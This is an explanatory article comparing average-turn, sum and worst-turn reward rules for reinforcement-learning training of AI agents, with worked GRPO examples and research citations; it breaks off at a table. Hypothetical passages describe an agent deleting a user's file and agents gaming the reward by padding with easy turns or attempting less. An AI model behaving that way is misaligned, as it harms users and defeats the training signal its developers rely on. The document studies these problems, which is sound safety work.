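# Worst-Turn and Average-Turn Rewards for Training AI Agents on Long Tasks

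## Turn scores, trajectory rewards and the ways to combine them

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps. At each step it takes an action, such as clicking a button, running code or sending a message, and then reads the result. Developers improve agents with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training makes the behaviour behind its better attempts more likely. An attempt at a long task can contain dozens or hundreds of steps, and a judge can score each one. But most training methods compare whole attempts, so they need a single score for each attempt.

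Average-turn reward is the mean of the step scores, and worst-turn reward is the lowest step score. Nine good steps can make up for one harmful step under the mean but not under the minimum, so the choice of rule is a safety question as well as a technical one. Other rules are also in use.

### Turns, judges and returns

In *OpenWebRL*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to carry out tasks on live websites. At each step, the model receives a screenshot, the page's address and a short text about what its last action changed. It writes out some reasoning and then calls one or more of 13 browser tools, such as clicking, typing or scrolling. For example, it can select a search box, enter a query and press Enter in one step. The attempt ends when the model calls a "done" tool with its answer or reaches its step limit, or when the browser fails.

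A turn is a single message, tool call or piece of reasoning that a judge scores as a unit. *T2SPO* (2026), a paper on training methods for agents, uses the term slightly differently, to mean one complete exchange between the agent and its environment. A trajectory is the whole sequence of turns in one attempt, which the older literature calls an episode.

Yang and colleagues judge only the finished trajectory. By default GPT-4.1, a model from OpenAI, reads the task, the answer, recent screenshots and the history. The trajectory earns a positive reward only if GPT-4.1 deems the task done and the agent kept to the required output format. Other teams score every turn, and their judges differ a good deal:

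- For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), people labelled individual steps of mathematical solutions as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers then trained a model to predict the labels, and its probability for "positive" became the step's score. Such a model is a process reward model.
- In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which concerns agents that act as caregivers, the judge is a set of fixed rules. They convert signs of distress in the patient, such as crying or groaning, into a number, and the turn's reward is the change that the agent's action brought about.
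- Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR-Steer*, prompt a language model to grade each reply for safety, usefulness and faithfulness. They add up the three grades with weights and rescale the result to lie between 0 and 1.

Under the last of these designs, an unsafe but very useful reply can get a middling score. The design therefore trades some safety against usefulness within a single turn, before the turns are combined, and no rule for combining them can undo that.

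The return is the final number that training assigns to a trajectory. In classical reinforcement learning, it is a discounted sum, $r_1+\gamma r_2+\gamma^2 r_3+\dots$, where $r_t$ is the reward at turn $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. For language models, developers commonly set $\gamma$ to 1, so the return is the plain sum of the turn rewards.

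The return enters training through the policy gradient. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model seen as a set of probabilities: given everything in front of the agent at turn $t$ (the state $s_t$), how likely is each possible action $a_t$? The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable weights. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, start from the goal of making the expected return as high as possible,

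$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\,[R(\tau)],$$

where $\tau$ is a trajectory that the current policy happens to produce and $R(\tau)$ is its return. The direction in which to change the weights is then

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

The sum over turns is the change to the model's weights that would make the agent's actual actions more probable, and $R(\tau)$ determines how strongly to apply it. How a website responds to a click does not depend on those weights, so the formula has no term for it, and sampled trajectories are enough to estimate the gradient. The formula holds for any return that depends only on the trajectory, so a developer can define $R(\tau)$ as the minimum or a quantile of the turn scores instead of their sum and still have a valid gradient.

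Raw returns work poorly as weights, however. If every return is positive, training makes every sampled action more likely, although it raises the bad ones less than the good ones. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, the policy's average return. The difference is called the advantage, and it measures how much better an action or a trajectory did than the baseline. Training then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

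### One group, two trajectories

Where does the baseline come from? An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict it, and that network is typically about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, which according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) is "rapidly becoming the standard for agentic training". The model makes several attempts at the same task, and the average of the group serves as the baseline. With $G$ attempts and returns $R_1,\dots,R_G$, attempt $i$ has the advantage

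$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)},$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the returns spread. In its basic form GRPO applies this one number to everything the model wrote in attempt $i$. Further terms keep any single update from moving the model too far.

For example, a group might contain only two attempts (*DeepSeekMath* used 64). Trajectory A has ten turns, nine scored 0.9 and one scored 0.1. Trajectory B also has ten turns, each scored 0.7. In this example, the 0.1 marks a serious lapse, such as deleting a file the user wanted to keep, and 0.7 marks acceptable but unremarkable work.

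If the return is the mean turn score, A gets 0.82 and B gets 0.70. The baseline is 0.76 and the standard deviation is 0.06, so A has an advantage of +1 and B has an advantage of −1. Training then makes all ten of A's turns more likely, including the one that deleted the file. If the return is the minimum, A gets 0.1 and B gets 0.7. The advantages swap signs, and training makes all ten of A's turns less likely, including the nine good ones.

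GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so its advantages don't reflect the size of the gap. B trails by 0.12 under the mean and leads by 0.60 under the minimum, but the advantages are plus and minus one in both cases. Hu and colleagues subtract the group average without dividing. In their version, the advantages would be plus and minus 0.06 under the mean and plus and minus 0.30 under the minimum, so switching rules would also change the strength of each update.

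Published systems define the return differently. *SLIC* (2026), which covers agents that tune analog circuits, allows either the reward at the end or some combination of the step rewards. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train agents that operate a computer through its screen. They add twice the mean step score to a score for the whole trajectory, and give every step the same advantage. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), a language model grades each of an agent's actions for new ground covered and for contribution. The process reward is the mean of these grades, with each unused action counted as −1, the lowest possible grade. This lowers the reward for short trajectories, which is one of several ways that length can bias a rule.

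### The aggregation rules

An aggregation rule reduces a trajectory's turn scores $r_1,\dots,r_T$ to one number. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026), which builds a process reward model for data-analysis agents, describes a sum or a mean as the typical choice. The sum and the mean rank trajectories of equal length identically but can disagree when lengths differ. Two other rules are the product of the scores and their minimum.

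Three further rules soften the minimum or look at a wider band of low scores. The soft minimum is a weighted average that leans toward the low scores. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, use the weights

$$w_t=\frac{e^{-r_t/\eta}}{\sum_{j} e^{-r_j/\eta}},$$

where $\eta$ is a temperature. As it falls toward zero, all the weight moves to the lowest score; as it grows, the weights even out and the result approaches the mean.

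For the other two rules, line the scores up from lowest to highest and write $r_{(1)}\le r_{(2)}\le\dots\le r_{(T)}$. The quantile at level $\alpha$ is the smallest score such that at least a share $\alpha$ of the turns lie at or below it. In a ten-turn trajectory the 20% quantile is the second-lowest score. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average of the worst share $\alpha$ of the scores: in ten turns at 20%, the average of the two lowest. (When $\alpha T$ is not a whole number, the last turn in the average counts in part.)

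| Rule | Formula | A | B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | $\sum_t r_t$ | 8.2 | 7.0 | A |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t r_t$ | 0.82 | 0.70 | A |
| Product | $\prod_t r_t$ | 0.039 | 0.028 | A |
| Minimum | $\min_t r_t$ | 0.1 | 0.7 | B |
| Soft minimum, temperature 1 | $\sum_t w_t r_t$ with $\eta=1$ | 0.74 | 0.70 | A |
| Soft minimum, temperature 0.1 | $\sum_t w_t r_t$ with $\eta=0.1$ | 0.10 | 0.70 | B |
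| 20% quantile | $r_{(k)}$ with $k=\lceil 0.2\,T\rceil$ | 0.9 | 0.7 | A |
| CVaR, worst 20% | $\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_{(i)}$ with $k=0.2\,T$ | 0.5 | 0.7 | B |

A still scores higher than B under the product, which is considered strict because a single zero makes the whole trajectory's score zero. A's bad turn would have to score below about 0.07 for B to overtake it. Under the mean, no score on that turn would put B ahead, because A would average 0.81 even with a zero there.

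The 20% quantile has a different problem: it ignores the bad turn, however low that turn scores. One turn in ten is less than a fifth of the trajectory, so the quantile lands on the second-lowest score, 0.9. CVaR at the same level averages over the whole tail, so its value depends on how bad the worst turn was.

Several of these rules have a parameter whose value can matter more than the choice of rule. CVaR favours B when it averages the worst three turns, ties at four, and favours A from five upward. The soft minimum favours B below a temperature of about 0.73 and A above it. The effect of a given temperature also depends on the scale of the scores. If the judge marked from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, a temperature of 1 would behave as 0.1 does in the table. Hu and colleagues use a mixture, $\lambda$ times the minimum plus $1-\lambda$ times the mean, and for these two trajectories any $\lambda$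 above one sixth puts B ahead. Someone who knows only that a developer "used CVaR" or "added a worst-turn term" therefore cannot tell whether nine good turns can make up for a bad one.

The choice of rule also depends on what the scores mean. According to *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), a product or a minimum is reasonable when each score is the probability that its step is correct. Many process reward models instead learn the chance of reaching the right final answer from the current point, which developers estimate by having a model finish the solution many times. These scores all predict the same outcome, so multiplying them counts the same information repeatedly. For such models, the paper reports clearly better results from the last score alone.

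Much of the older evidence on aggregation comes from tasks where a model writes many solutions to a mathematical problem and the highest-scoring one is selected. The choice of aggregation rule often matters little in these tasks. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, selecting from 1,860 solutions per problem gave 78.2% correct answers using the product of the step scores and 77.6% using the minimum. *Grounding the Score* (2026) reports best or near-best results for the geometric mean, the $T$-th root of the product, which removes the product's bias against long solutions. Simpler rules, such as the share of correct steps or the position of the first error, generally gave similar gains.

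A flawed aggregation rule does more harm in training than in selection, because a selector only chooses among existing solutions, whereas training shifts the policy toward whatever the rule rewards over thousands of updates. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) kept the rewards fixed and changed only the aggregation rule. In a simulated moon landing, an agent that maximized the discounted sum learned a balanced descent. With the minimum, it descended cautiously and avoided sudden bursts of thrust. With the maximum, it fired its engines aggressively and risked hard landings. With the sum minus the variance, it stayed in the air until the mission ended, because any landing, good or bad, brings an extreme reward. The experiment shows that aggregation alone can change what an agent learns, although the simulator supplied exact rewards, which no judge of a language-model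 agent can do.

### Averaging over trajectories

All these rules combine the turns of one trajectory. But a policy produces many trajectories of varying quality, and the training objective has to combine those too. These are separate choices, though discussions of "worst-case" training often conflate them.

Cheng and colleagues state their objective as maximizing $\mathbb{E}[\min(r_1,\dots,r_n)]$, where the minimum is over the steps in an attempt and the expectation is an ordinary average over problems and attempts. Hu and colleagues likewise maximize the expected value of their mixture. Such objectives penalize bad turns within an attempt heavily, but an occasional terrible attempt has little effect on the average.

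The same problem arises across trajectories, and the numbers from A and B can illustrate it. Suppose that under policy P the worst turn scores 0.9 in nine trajectories out of ten and 0.1 in the tenth, while under policy Q the worst turn always scores 0.7. The expected worst-turn score is 0.82 for P and 0.70 for Q, so training on that objective favours P, even though P has a serious lapse in one job out of ten. A developer who wants Q needs an objective that also accounts for the worst trajectories, such as the average return of the worst 20% of them (0.5 for P, 0.7 for Q). Optimizing such a measure requires different methods. CVaR can thus refer to the worst turns in a trajectory or to the worst trajectories of a policy, and a claim about one does not carry over to the other.

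It also matters whether the minimum is taken before or after averaging over attempts. Suppose a policy always produces a trajectory like A, but with the bad turn at a random position. Over many attempts, each of the ten positions averages 0.82, so the minimum of the expected scores is 0.82. The expected minimum is 0.1, because every attempt contains the bad turn, and this is the relevant quantity for a user whose file is gone. Tang and colleagues regard both quantities as legitimate objectives for different purposes, but they report that an early method for maximizing the highest reward, by Quah and Quek in 2006, reversed the order of the operations by mistake.

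Averages over trajectories can also hide poor performance on rare cases. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) describes agents that gather information about a patient before committing to a decision. GRPO with a reward only for the final outcome could raise the overall value of the agents' decisions while the agents collected less evidence and did worse on rare high-risk cases. An average over cases allows this because rare cases carry little weight. The researchers addressed the problem mainly by giving credit for gathering information rather than by changing the average, so they did not test whether a tail objective would help.

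### Where the views part

Researchers take four broad approaches to combining turn scores. Some average or sum the scores, some score a trajectory by its worst turn, and some use a tail measure such as CVaR. Others keep safety out of the combined score and give it a separate limit or veto. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* states, "Safety failures cannot be traded against task progress." Much of the disagreement is about four questions.

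Basic GRPO rewards or penalizes all ten turns of trajectory A equally, whichever rule produced its return. Taking the minimum identifies the lowest-scoring turn, but this helps assign credit only if the training method uses that information, and the turns that led up to the lapse may deserve some of the blame.

A single scoring mistake by the judge can change the minimum much more than the mean. If A's bad turn really deserved 0.9 and the judge scored it too low, the mean is off by 0.08 and the minimum by 0.8. Scoring mistakes are common. For example, on a deliberately hard set of computer-use tasks, the judge that Wan and colleagues trained flagged about a third of the steps that people had marked as errors, and fewer than half of the steps it flagged were errors.

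If the reward is the mean of the turn scores, an agent can offset a bad turn by adding easy turns that score well. Extra easy turns don't raise the minimum score, but rewarding the minimum can favor an agent that attempts less, because it has fewer chances to fail.

Only experiments can show which rule makes agents safer once people use them. A policy trained on comparisons like this one won't necessarily delete fewer files, even though B may look like the safer trajectory. The result depends on the other three answers and on whether the judge noticed the deletion.

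## The case for averaging or summing turn scores

The return in classical reinforcement learning is a sum, largely because a sum is easy to take apart. The mathematician Richard Bellman noted in the 1950s that the value of a situation, meaning the total reward an agent can expect from there on, equals the reward for the present turn plus the discounted value of whatever situation comes next:

$$v(s_t)=\mathbb{E}\,[\,r_t+\gamma\,v(s_{t+1})\,].$$

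An algorithm can therefore improve its estimate of $v(s_t)$ after a single turn, before the task ends. *General non-linear Bellman equations* (van Hasselt, Quan and colleagues, 2019) studies recursions that replace the sum with another function of $r_t$ and $v(s_{t+1})$. The minimum also fits this pattern, since the lowest score in a trajectory is the lower of the current score and the lowest later score.

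But a recursion that keeps only the average of later outcomes can miscalculate the expected minimum, though not the expected sum. Suppose the present turn scores 0.5 and the worst later turn is equally likely to score 0.9 or 0.1, which averages 0.5. The recursion would put the expected minimum at 0.5. The correct figure is 0.3, because the trajectory's minimum will be 0.5 half the time and 0.1 the other half. If 0.9 and 0.1 were instead the possible totals of the later turns, the expected sum would be 0.5 plus 0.5, regardless of the spread of outcomes.

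Summing also keeps past rewards from affecting which option is best next, because they add the same constant to every option. If the reward is the minimum turn score, past turns can affect the choice, since an agent that has already scored 0.1 on one turn loses no reward by scoring 0.1 again.

Every turn also affects the sum. In trajectory B, where all ten turns score 0.7, improving one of them to 0.9 raises the sum by 0.2 but leaves the minimum unchanged. This matters most on hard tasks. If every attempt in a GRPO group contains at least one turn at 0.1 and none lower, the minimums are equal, so the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Summing would still give a higher reward to an attempt with one such turn than to an otherwise similar attempt with four. Averaging also partly cancels the judge's errors if they are independent, because some will be too high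 and others too low.

### Harms that add up

For some harms, the sum is the right measure. An agent that answers customers' emails might leak one customer's record or ten, one per email. If each leak scores 0.1, the minimum is 0.1 in both cases, although ten leaks are about ten times as bad as one. The sum is also the right measure for faults that a coding agent introduces into a program, or for money it wastes.

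The mean is a different matter, because it measures a rate. Three faults in 20 turns is a worse rate than four faults in 40 turns, so the mean prefers the second trajectory, which has more faults. To count harm, a developer should give harmless turns a cost of zero and add up the costs. (Adding up positive scores creates a different problem, since an agent can then earn more by taking more turns.)

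Even then, the scores have to be proportional to the harm, and judges' scores often aren't. A score between 0 and 1 has a floor, so a turn that leaks one record and a turn that leaks a million may both score near zero. Adding scores also treats a fall from 0.9 to 0.7 as being as bad as a fall from 0.3 to 0.1, though the two may not be equally bad when a language model assigns the scores. Finding the minimum requires only the order of the scores, which is an advantage when the numbers mean little beyond that order.

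### Are sums enough for every goal?

A more ambitious argument is that sums can express any goal. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives over time. If he is right, a developer who wants to protect the worst turn only has to find the right turn rewards and add them up.

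Whether the hypothesis is true depends on what counts as a goal. If the goal is one particular behaviour, with a fixed action for each situation, *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that the hypothesis is trivially true, because the reward can be +1 for each action that matches the behaviour and −1 for any other. That is little help to someone who doesn't know the ideal behaviour in advance. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) want the reward to rank imperfect policies correctly as well, because training rarely finds the best possible policy.

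Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, including preferences between gambles over histories. They prove that a sum of turn rewards can represent those preferences if and only if five conditions hold:

- Completeness: for any two options, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
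- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, never changes which is better.
- Continuity: if Y ranks between X and Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same turn in front of two histories multiplies the gap in value between them by a fixed factor, which may depend on that turn but not on the histories.

The first four axioms are the standard ones of expected utility theory. The fifth is new, and it allows each turn to have its own reward. If $u$ is the value of a history, then adding turn $t$ in front of history $h$ gives $u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h)$, which is the same split as Bellman's.

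The expected worst-turn score satisfies the first four conditions but fails the fifth, because putting the same turn before two histories doesn't always scale the gap between their scores by the same factor. If the histories' lowest scores are 0.9 and 0.1, putting a turn that scores 0.5 before each shrinks the gap from 0.8 to 0.4, a factor of one half. If their lowest scores are 0.9 and 0.6, the same turn shrinks the gap from 0.3 to 0, a factor of zero.

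The average-turn return also fails when trajectories differ in length. Adding the same turn to two one-turn histories halves the gap between their averages, but adding it to two nine-turn histories shrinks the gap by only a tenth. So the theorem supports summing turn scores, but it supports averaging them only if all trajectories are equally long.

Bowling and colleagues note that even without the fifth condition, the first four are enough if the reward for a turn may depend on everything that came before it. The reward is then the change in value from that turn. For the minimum, that means penalizing each turn by however much it lowers the worst score so far, which is the only number that has to be remembered. The penalties add up to the minimum, so a sum can express worst-turn reward, but only because the rewards were already calculated from the minimum. The reward hypothesis doesn't settle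 the practical dispute, which is about adding up scores that a judge gave to each turn on its own merits.

The limits of ordinary sums are clearest when risk matters. A policy that always earns 5 may be preferable to one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise, even though the second has a higher expected return of 5.5. Economists model this caution by applying a curved function to the total, so that each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Skalse and Abate prove that no rescoring of individual turns can have this effect. If two reward functions rank all possible trajectories identically, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then one return is a shifted and rescaled copy of the other. None of the standard risk-averse utility functions merely shifts and rescales the return.

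In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1 for itself. If it values a steady total enough, it should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. The right action therefore depends on what happened earlier, which a reward based only on the current turn can't express.

Skalse and Abate show that the restriction can disappear when the possible trajectories form a tree, so that each state has only one path leading to it. This exception matters for language models because an agent that keeps its full transcript in view meets the condition. Skalse and Abate give the exception little weight, because building the reward requires detailed knowledge of the environment and that reward won't carry over to a different one. Some systems also shorten or rewrite the context during long tasks, so their agents don't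 keep the full transcript. The theorem doesn't rule out training a risk-averse agent, but it shows that doing so requires changing the training objective and not just the turn scores.

Hard limits conflict with a different condition, independence. Suppose a developer allows violations in at most 10% of jobs. Policy X never commits one and earns 5, while policy Y commits one in 20% of jobs and earns 10. X is better because Y breaks the limit. If each policy is then mixed half and half with a third that never commits violations, the mixture with Y has a violation rate of exactly 10%, so it is allowed. It also earns more than the mixture with X, so the preference flips, which independence forbids. Bowling and colleagues give an example with the same structure, and another in which a limit breaks continuity. One can count this against hard limits or against independence. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement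 Learning* (2024) leans toward the second reading, arguing that anyone who accepts the hypothesis has already ruled out goals that can't be compared or measured on a common scale. A developer who refuses to say how much saved time is worth one leaked medical record has such a goal.

### Can a large penalty protect the worst turn?

The usual reply to these objections is that developers can give an intolerable violation a huge negative score and keep the sum. *ROSARL* (2023) similarly argues that developers should improve the reward function rather than add a separate cost signal, which would be another quantity to specify and would change the learning objective.

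A large enough penalty for violations works when scoring a single trajectory. Suppose there are at most $N$ turns, each scored between 0 and 1, and each violation subtracts $M$ from the total, where $M$ is greater than $N$. Any trajectory with a violation then has a negative total, so it ranks below any trajectory without one, whose total is at least zero. With ten turns and a penalty of 11, trajectory A falls from 8.2 to −2.8, far below B's 7.0. The penalty improves on the minimum in one respect, because a second violation subtracts another 11.

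However, agents choose between actions with uncertain outcomes. An agent that maximizes the expected sum will accept a probability $p$ of a violation whenever the gain exceeds $p\times M$. With $M=11$ and a 1% chance of deleting the wrong file, that threshold is 0.11. If skipping a check adds 0.2 to the score, the agent will skip the check, and over a thousand jobs about ten users will lose a file. To deter every action whose chance of causing a violation is at least $p$, when the possible gain is as large as $N$, the penalty has to exceed $N/p$. With $N=10$, that is 1,000 for a 1% risk and 10,000 for a 0.1% risk. Whatever the penalty, the agent will still accept a small enough risk.

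This objection is sound, but it applies to expected values in general, including the expected minimum, so it is no reason to prefer the minimum. The same weakness led the expected minimum to rank policy P, which has a serious lapse in one job out of ten, above the steadier policy Q. With scores between 0 and 1, a violation can lower the minimum by at most 1, so the minimum penalises rare disasters less than a sum with a large penalty does. And if $M$ is a realistic estimate of the damage, it is sensible to accept small risks for larger gains.

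The penalty protects only against violations that someone has listed. A turn that scores 0.3 without breaking a listed rule gets no penalty, and good turns can still make up for its low score.

Setting the penalty is also hard. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) formalizes, for control tasks, the question of how large a constant penalty for entering a failure state must be to produce the same best controller as a rule against ever entering one. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) reports that a large enough finite penalty achieves this in the standard case. When training also rewards the policy for keeping its choices somewhat random, a common technique called entropy regularization, a large enough penalty can bring the policy as close to safe as desired, but not make it completely safe. Language models are closer to this second case because they sample their words and give almost every action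 some small probability.

Large penalties also have side effects. According to *ROSARL*, penalties that are too small lead to unsafe behaviour, ones that are too large can slow learning, and an expert has to find the right size for each new environment. *CSPO* (2026) considers penalties on the amount by which expected cost exceeds a limit. Smooth penalties of this type typically match the original constraint only as the coefficient goes to infinity, and large coefficients can make training updates noisier and the agent too cautious.

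GRPO adds another problem because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's returns. In a group of eight attempts at a task, for example, seven might be harmless, with returns spread evenly between 6 and 8, while one has a violation and a return of −1,000. The violating attempt gets an advantage of about −2.65 and the others about +0.38 each. Changing −1,000 to −1,000,000 leaves those advantages almost the same, so past a certain point, increasing the penalty barely discourages violations any further. The large penalty also nearly erases the differences between the harmless attempts. The best and worst of the seven would be about 3 apart in advantage without the violating attempt, but with it and a return of −1,000 they are only 0.006 apart.

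### How developers average and sum

Published systems mostly use averages and sums for reasons largely unrelated to these arguments. Wan and colleagues' SeekJudge reward adds twice the mean step score to a score for the whole trajectory. They chose the mean so that an agent gets no extra reward for taking more steps. Their judge sorts each step into one of nine classes with fixed scores. A step that completes part of the task scores 0.15, an ordinary correct step scores 0, and a wrong action that affects the result scores −0.15.

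With these numbers, one wrong action in a 15-step attempt lowers the reward by 0.02 compared with an ordinary step, and one completed sub-goal exactly offsets it. In a five-step attempt, the same mistake lowers the reward by 0.06. Averaging therefore removes the reward for extra steps, but it also reduces the penalty for each mistake in a longer attempt.

Adding the step scores seemed to help when Wan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter agent to use presentation software, with success on test tasks rising from 33.6% to 38.8%. Repeated runs varied by about 2 points (one standard deviation), so a 5.2-point gap between two runs is suggestive but not conclusive. They also tried adding each step's own score to that step's reward, which changed test success by anywhere from −10.0 to +10.3 points across six settings, with no consistent gain. They never tuned the weight of 2. The experiments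 measured whether the agent finished its tasks, so they can't show whether averaging makes an agent more or less likely to do damage along the way.

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), which describes models from the Chinese company MiniMax, uses a sum. Its agents work through trajectories of up to 192,000 tokens (word fragments) with thousands of actions, and a single reward at the end says too little about which of those actions helped. Each step therefore gets a weighted sum of three rewards:

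$$r_t=\alpha\,r_t^{\text{process}}+\beta\,r_t^{\text{speed}}+r_t^{\text{perf}}.$$

The process term penalizes faults such as mixing languages or calling a tool in the wrong format, and rewards well-structured reasoning. The speed term rewards finishing quickly relative to a reference time, and the last term covers performance on the task.

Training then weights each action by its reward-to-go, the sum of the rewards from that step onward, minus a baseline. If the deletion in trajectory A happens on turn 5, the undiscounted reward-to-go is 8.2 at turn 1, 4.6 at turn 5 and 4.5 at turn 6. The deletion counts against turn 5 and the turns before it, which might have caused it, but not against later turns. Reward-to-go takes almost no extra work to compute when rewards are summed, and MiniMax adopted it to make the updates less noisy over long tasks. The stated reasons are all about efficient learning.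 The design shows that sums are practical at this scale, but it provides little evidence about their safety because none of the three terms is specifically about harm to the user.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety*, do aim at safety, in conversations that combine text and images. They argue that some turns matter more than others and that a plain average ignores this. For each prompt they sample eight attempts, and a judge scores every turn for helpfulness and safety. The weight of a turn grows with

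$$U_t=\mathrm{Var}_t\cdot e^{-\bar r_t},$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_t$ is the variance of that turn's safety scores across the eight attempts and $\bar r_t$ is their mean. If some attempts refuse a dangerous request and others comply, the variance is high and the turn gets more weight. A softmax, which turns the values $U_t$ into positive weights that add up to 1, gives $\alpha_t$, and the reward is the weighted average of safety plus 0.1 times helpfulness.

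This is still an average. All eight attempts share the same weights, so within any one attempt a safe turn can make up for an unsafe one. How far it departs from a plain average depends on the judge's scale. If safety scores ran from 0 to 1, the most uncertain turn possible would get only about 17% more weight than a turn on which all attempts agree. On a scale from 0 to 10, it could get more than twenty times the weight. The formula also gives no extra weight to a turn on which all eight attempts are equally unsafe, because the variance is then zero. The exponential term doesn't change this, since it is multiplied by that zero, although Zhu and colleagues believe it handles the case. GRPO couldn't learn much about safety from such a turn anyway, because it works by comparing attempts.

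The results are good overall. On a test of eight-turn conversations, one model's share of unsafe replies fell from 48.9% to 28.1%. But the training also included a first stage that taught the model to refuse, and reinforcement learning without that stage brought only modest gains. The main ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, compares these two stages but not variance weights with equal weights, so the improvement can't be credited to the weighting.

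### Do average scores match judgments of whole conversations?

Averaging turn scores is easier to defend if the average agrees with the score a judge gives after reading the whole conversation. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that it does. In the study, a language model played users with conditions such as depression, psychosis or mania in 810 conversations with nine chatbots. One model scored each exchange for concerning behaviour, and another scored each conversation as a whole. The mean of the exchange scores had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the whole-conversation score (1 would mean that both put the conversations in exactly the same order).

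The audit also supports the idea that some harm builds up over a conversation. Concerning behaviour generally increased as conversations went on, often through replies that would have seemed supportive on their own. When the researchers replaced a chatbot's first seriously concerning reply with a safer one, its later replies were less concerning, and the effect was still detectable five exchanges later. If the reward were the sum of turn scores, the safer reply would get credit for all of those improvements.

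Still, the correlation is weaker evidence for averaging than it looks. Weilnhammer and colleagues don't report how well the worst exchange score would have tracked the overall judgment, and it might have done just as well. Some chatbots were safe almost throughout and others were concerning almost throughout, and for those the mean and the worst score tell much the same story. Conversations lasted at most ten exchanges and could end as soon as the simulated user judged that the chatbot had failed, which left little room for good replies to dilute a bad one. (Extending the shorter conversations to ten exchanges changed the whole-conversation scores only slightly, but the researchers' check didn't revisit the comparison with the mean.)

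The scores are also limited because the judge saw each exchange without the rest of the conversation, so it could miss harm that depended on context. Its agreement with clinicians on individual exchanges was moderate, at 0.49, although the clinicians agreed with one another less, at 0.41. The users were also simulated. Finally, a correlation across all 810 conversations can't show whether the average would detect one dangerous reply in the middle of a long, helpful conversation, which would be the closest parallel to an agent that deletes a file.

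## The case for scoring a trajectory by its worst turn

Supporters of worst-turn reward start from tasks in which a single failure settles the outcome, however good the other turns are. If an agent deletes a file, for example, nine good turns do not bring it back. Supporters argue that a rule that lets other turns make up for such a failure measures the wrong thing. Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, call such tasks weakest-link problems.

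Data in a communication network crosses a series of links, and the route is only as fast as the slowest one. Cui and Yu (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Cumulative Objective*, use routing to argue that for some tasks the minimum is the natural objective and not just a cautious substitute for the sum. Similarly, one invalid step in a mathematical proof leaves the conclusion unsupported, however careful the rest is. PURE, Cheng and colleagues' training method for mathematical solutions, accordingly scores a solution by its weakest step. For an agent, the closest equivalent is an irreversible action, such as wiping a database that has no backup or sending a confidential document to a stranger, because good conduct afterwards can't undo it.

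### Where the weakest-link argument holds

The argument assumes that later turns cannot repair the damage and that the worst turn largely determines how bad the whole trajectory was. Publishing someone's home address meets both conditions. So do some physical harms, where the peak matters far more than the total. For example, a spacecraft overheats at its top speed, and a robot's joint breaks under its hardest impact.

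The second assumption fails when harm adds up, as when an agent leaks ten customer records, one per email. Repairable mistakes violate the first. Suppose a coding agent introduces a bug on turn 3, sees a test fail on turn 4 and fixes the bug on turn 5. The user gets a working program, but the minimum is still turn 3's low score. Even a proof can be valid despite a bad step if its author drops that line of reasoning and the conclusion doesn't depend on it. Training on the minimum could therefore discourage an agent from experimenting where mistakes are easy to fix. A judge can avoid this by giving low scores only to errors that remain at the end, but then it has to read the later turns before it scores the earlier ones.

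The weakest-link argument applies better when scores measure how bad a turn was than when they measure how likely the turn is to be wrong. Suppose each score in the proof example is the probability that a step is valid, and the steps' errors are independent. The probability that the whole proof is valid is then the product of the scores. For ten steps at 0.9, the product is about 0.35, while the minimum is 0.9. The minimum is only an upper limit on the probability that the proof is valid.

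### Rewriting the minimum as a sum

Methods that need only the return of the whole trajectory, such as basic GRPO, can optimize a worst-turn score because the policy gradient is valid for any return. But many other methods estimate the value of each situation along the way, and their standard versions assume that rewards are added together. Nägele and colleagues turn the penalty for each new low into rewards that those methods can use.

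Let the running minimum $h_t$ be the lowest score before turn $t$. The first turn's reward is its own score, and every later turn gets

$$r'_t=\min(0,\;r_t-h_t),\qquad h_{t+1}=\min(h_t,\,r_t).$$

A turn that sets no new low gets zero, and a turn that does set one loses the size of the drop. Here is a five-turn trajectory:

| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
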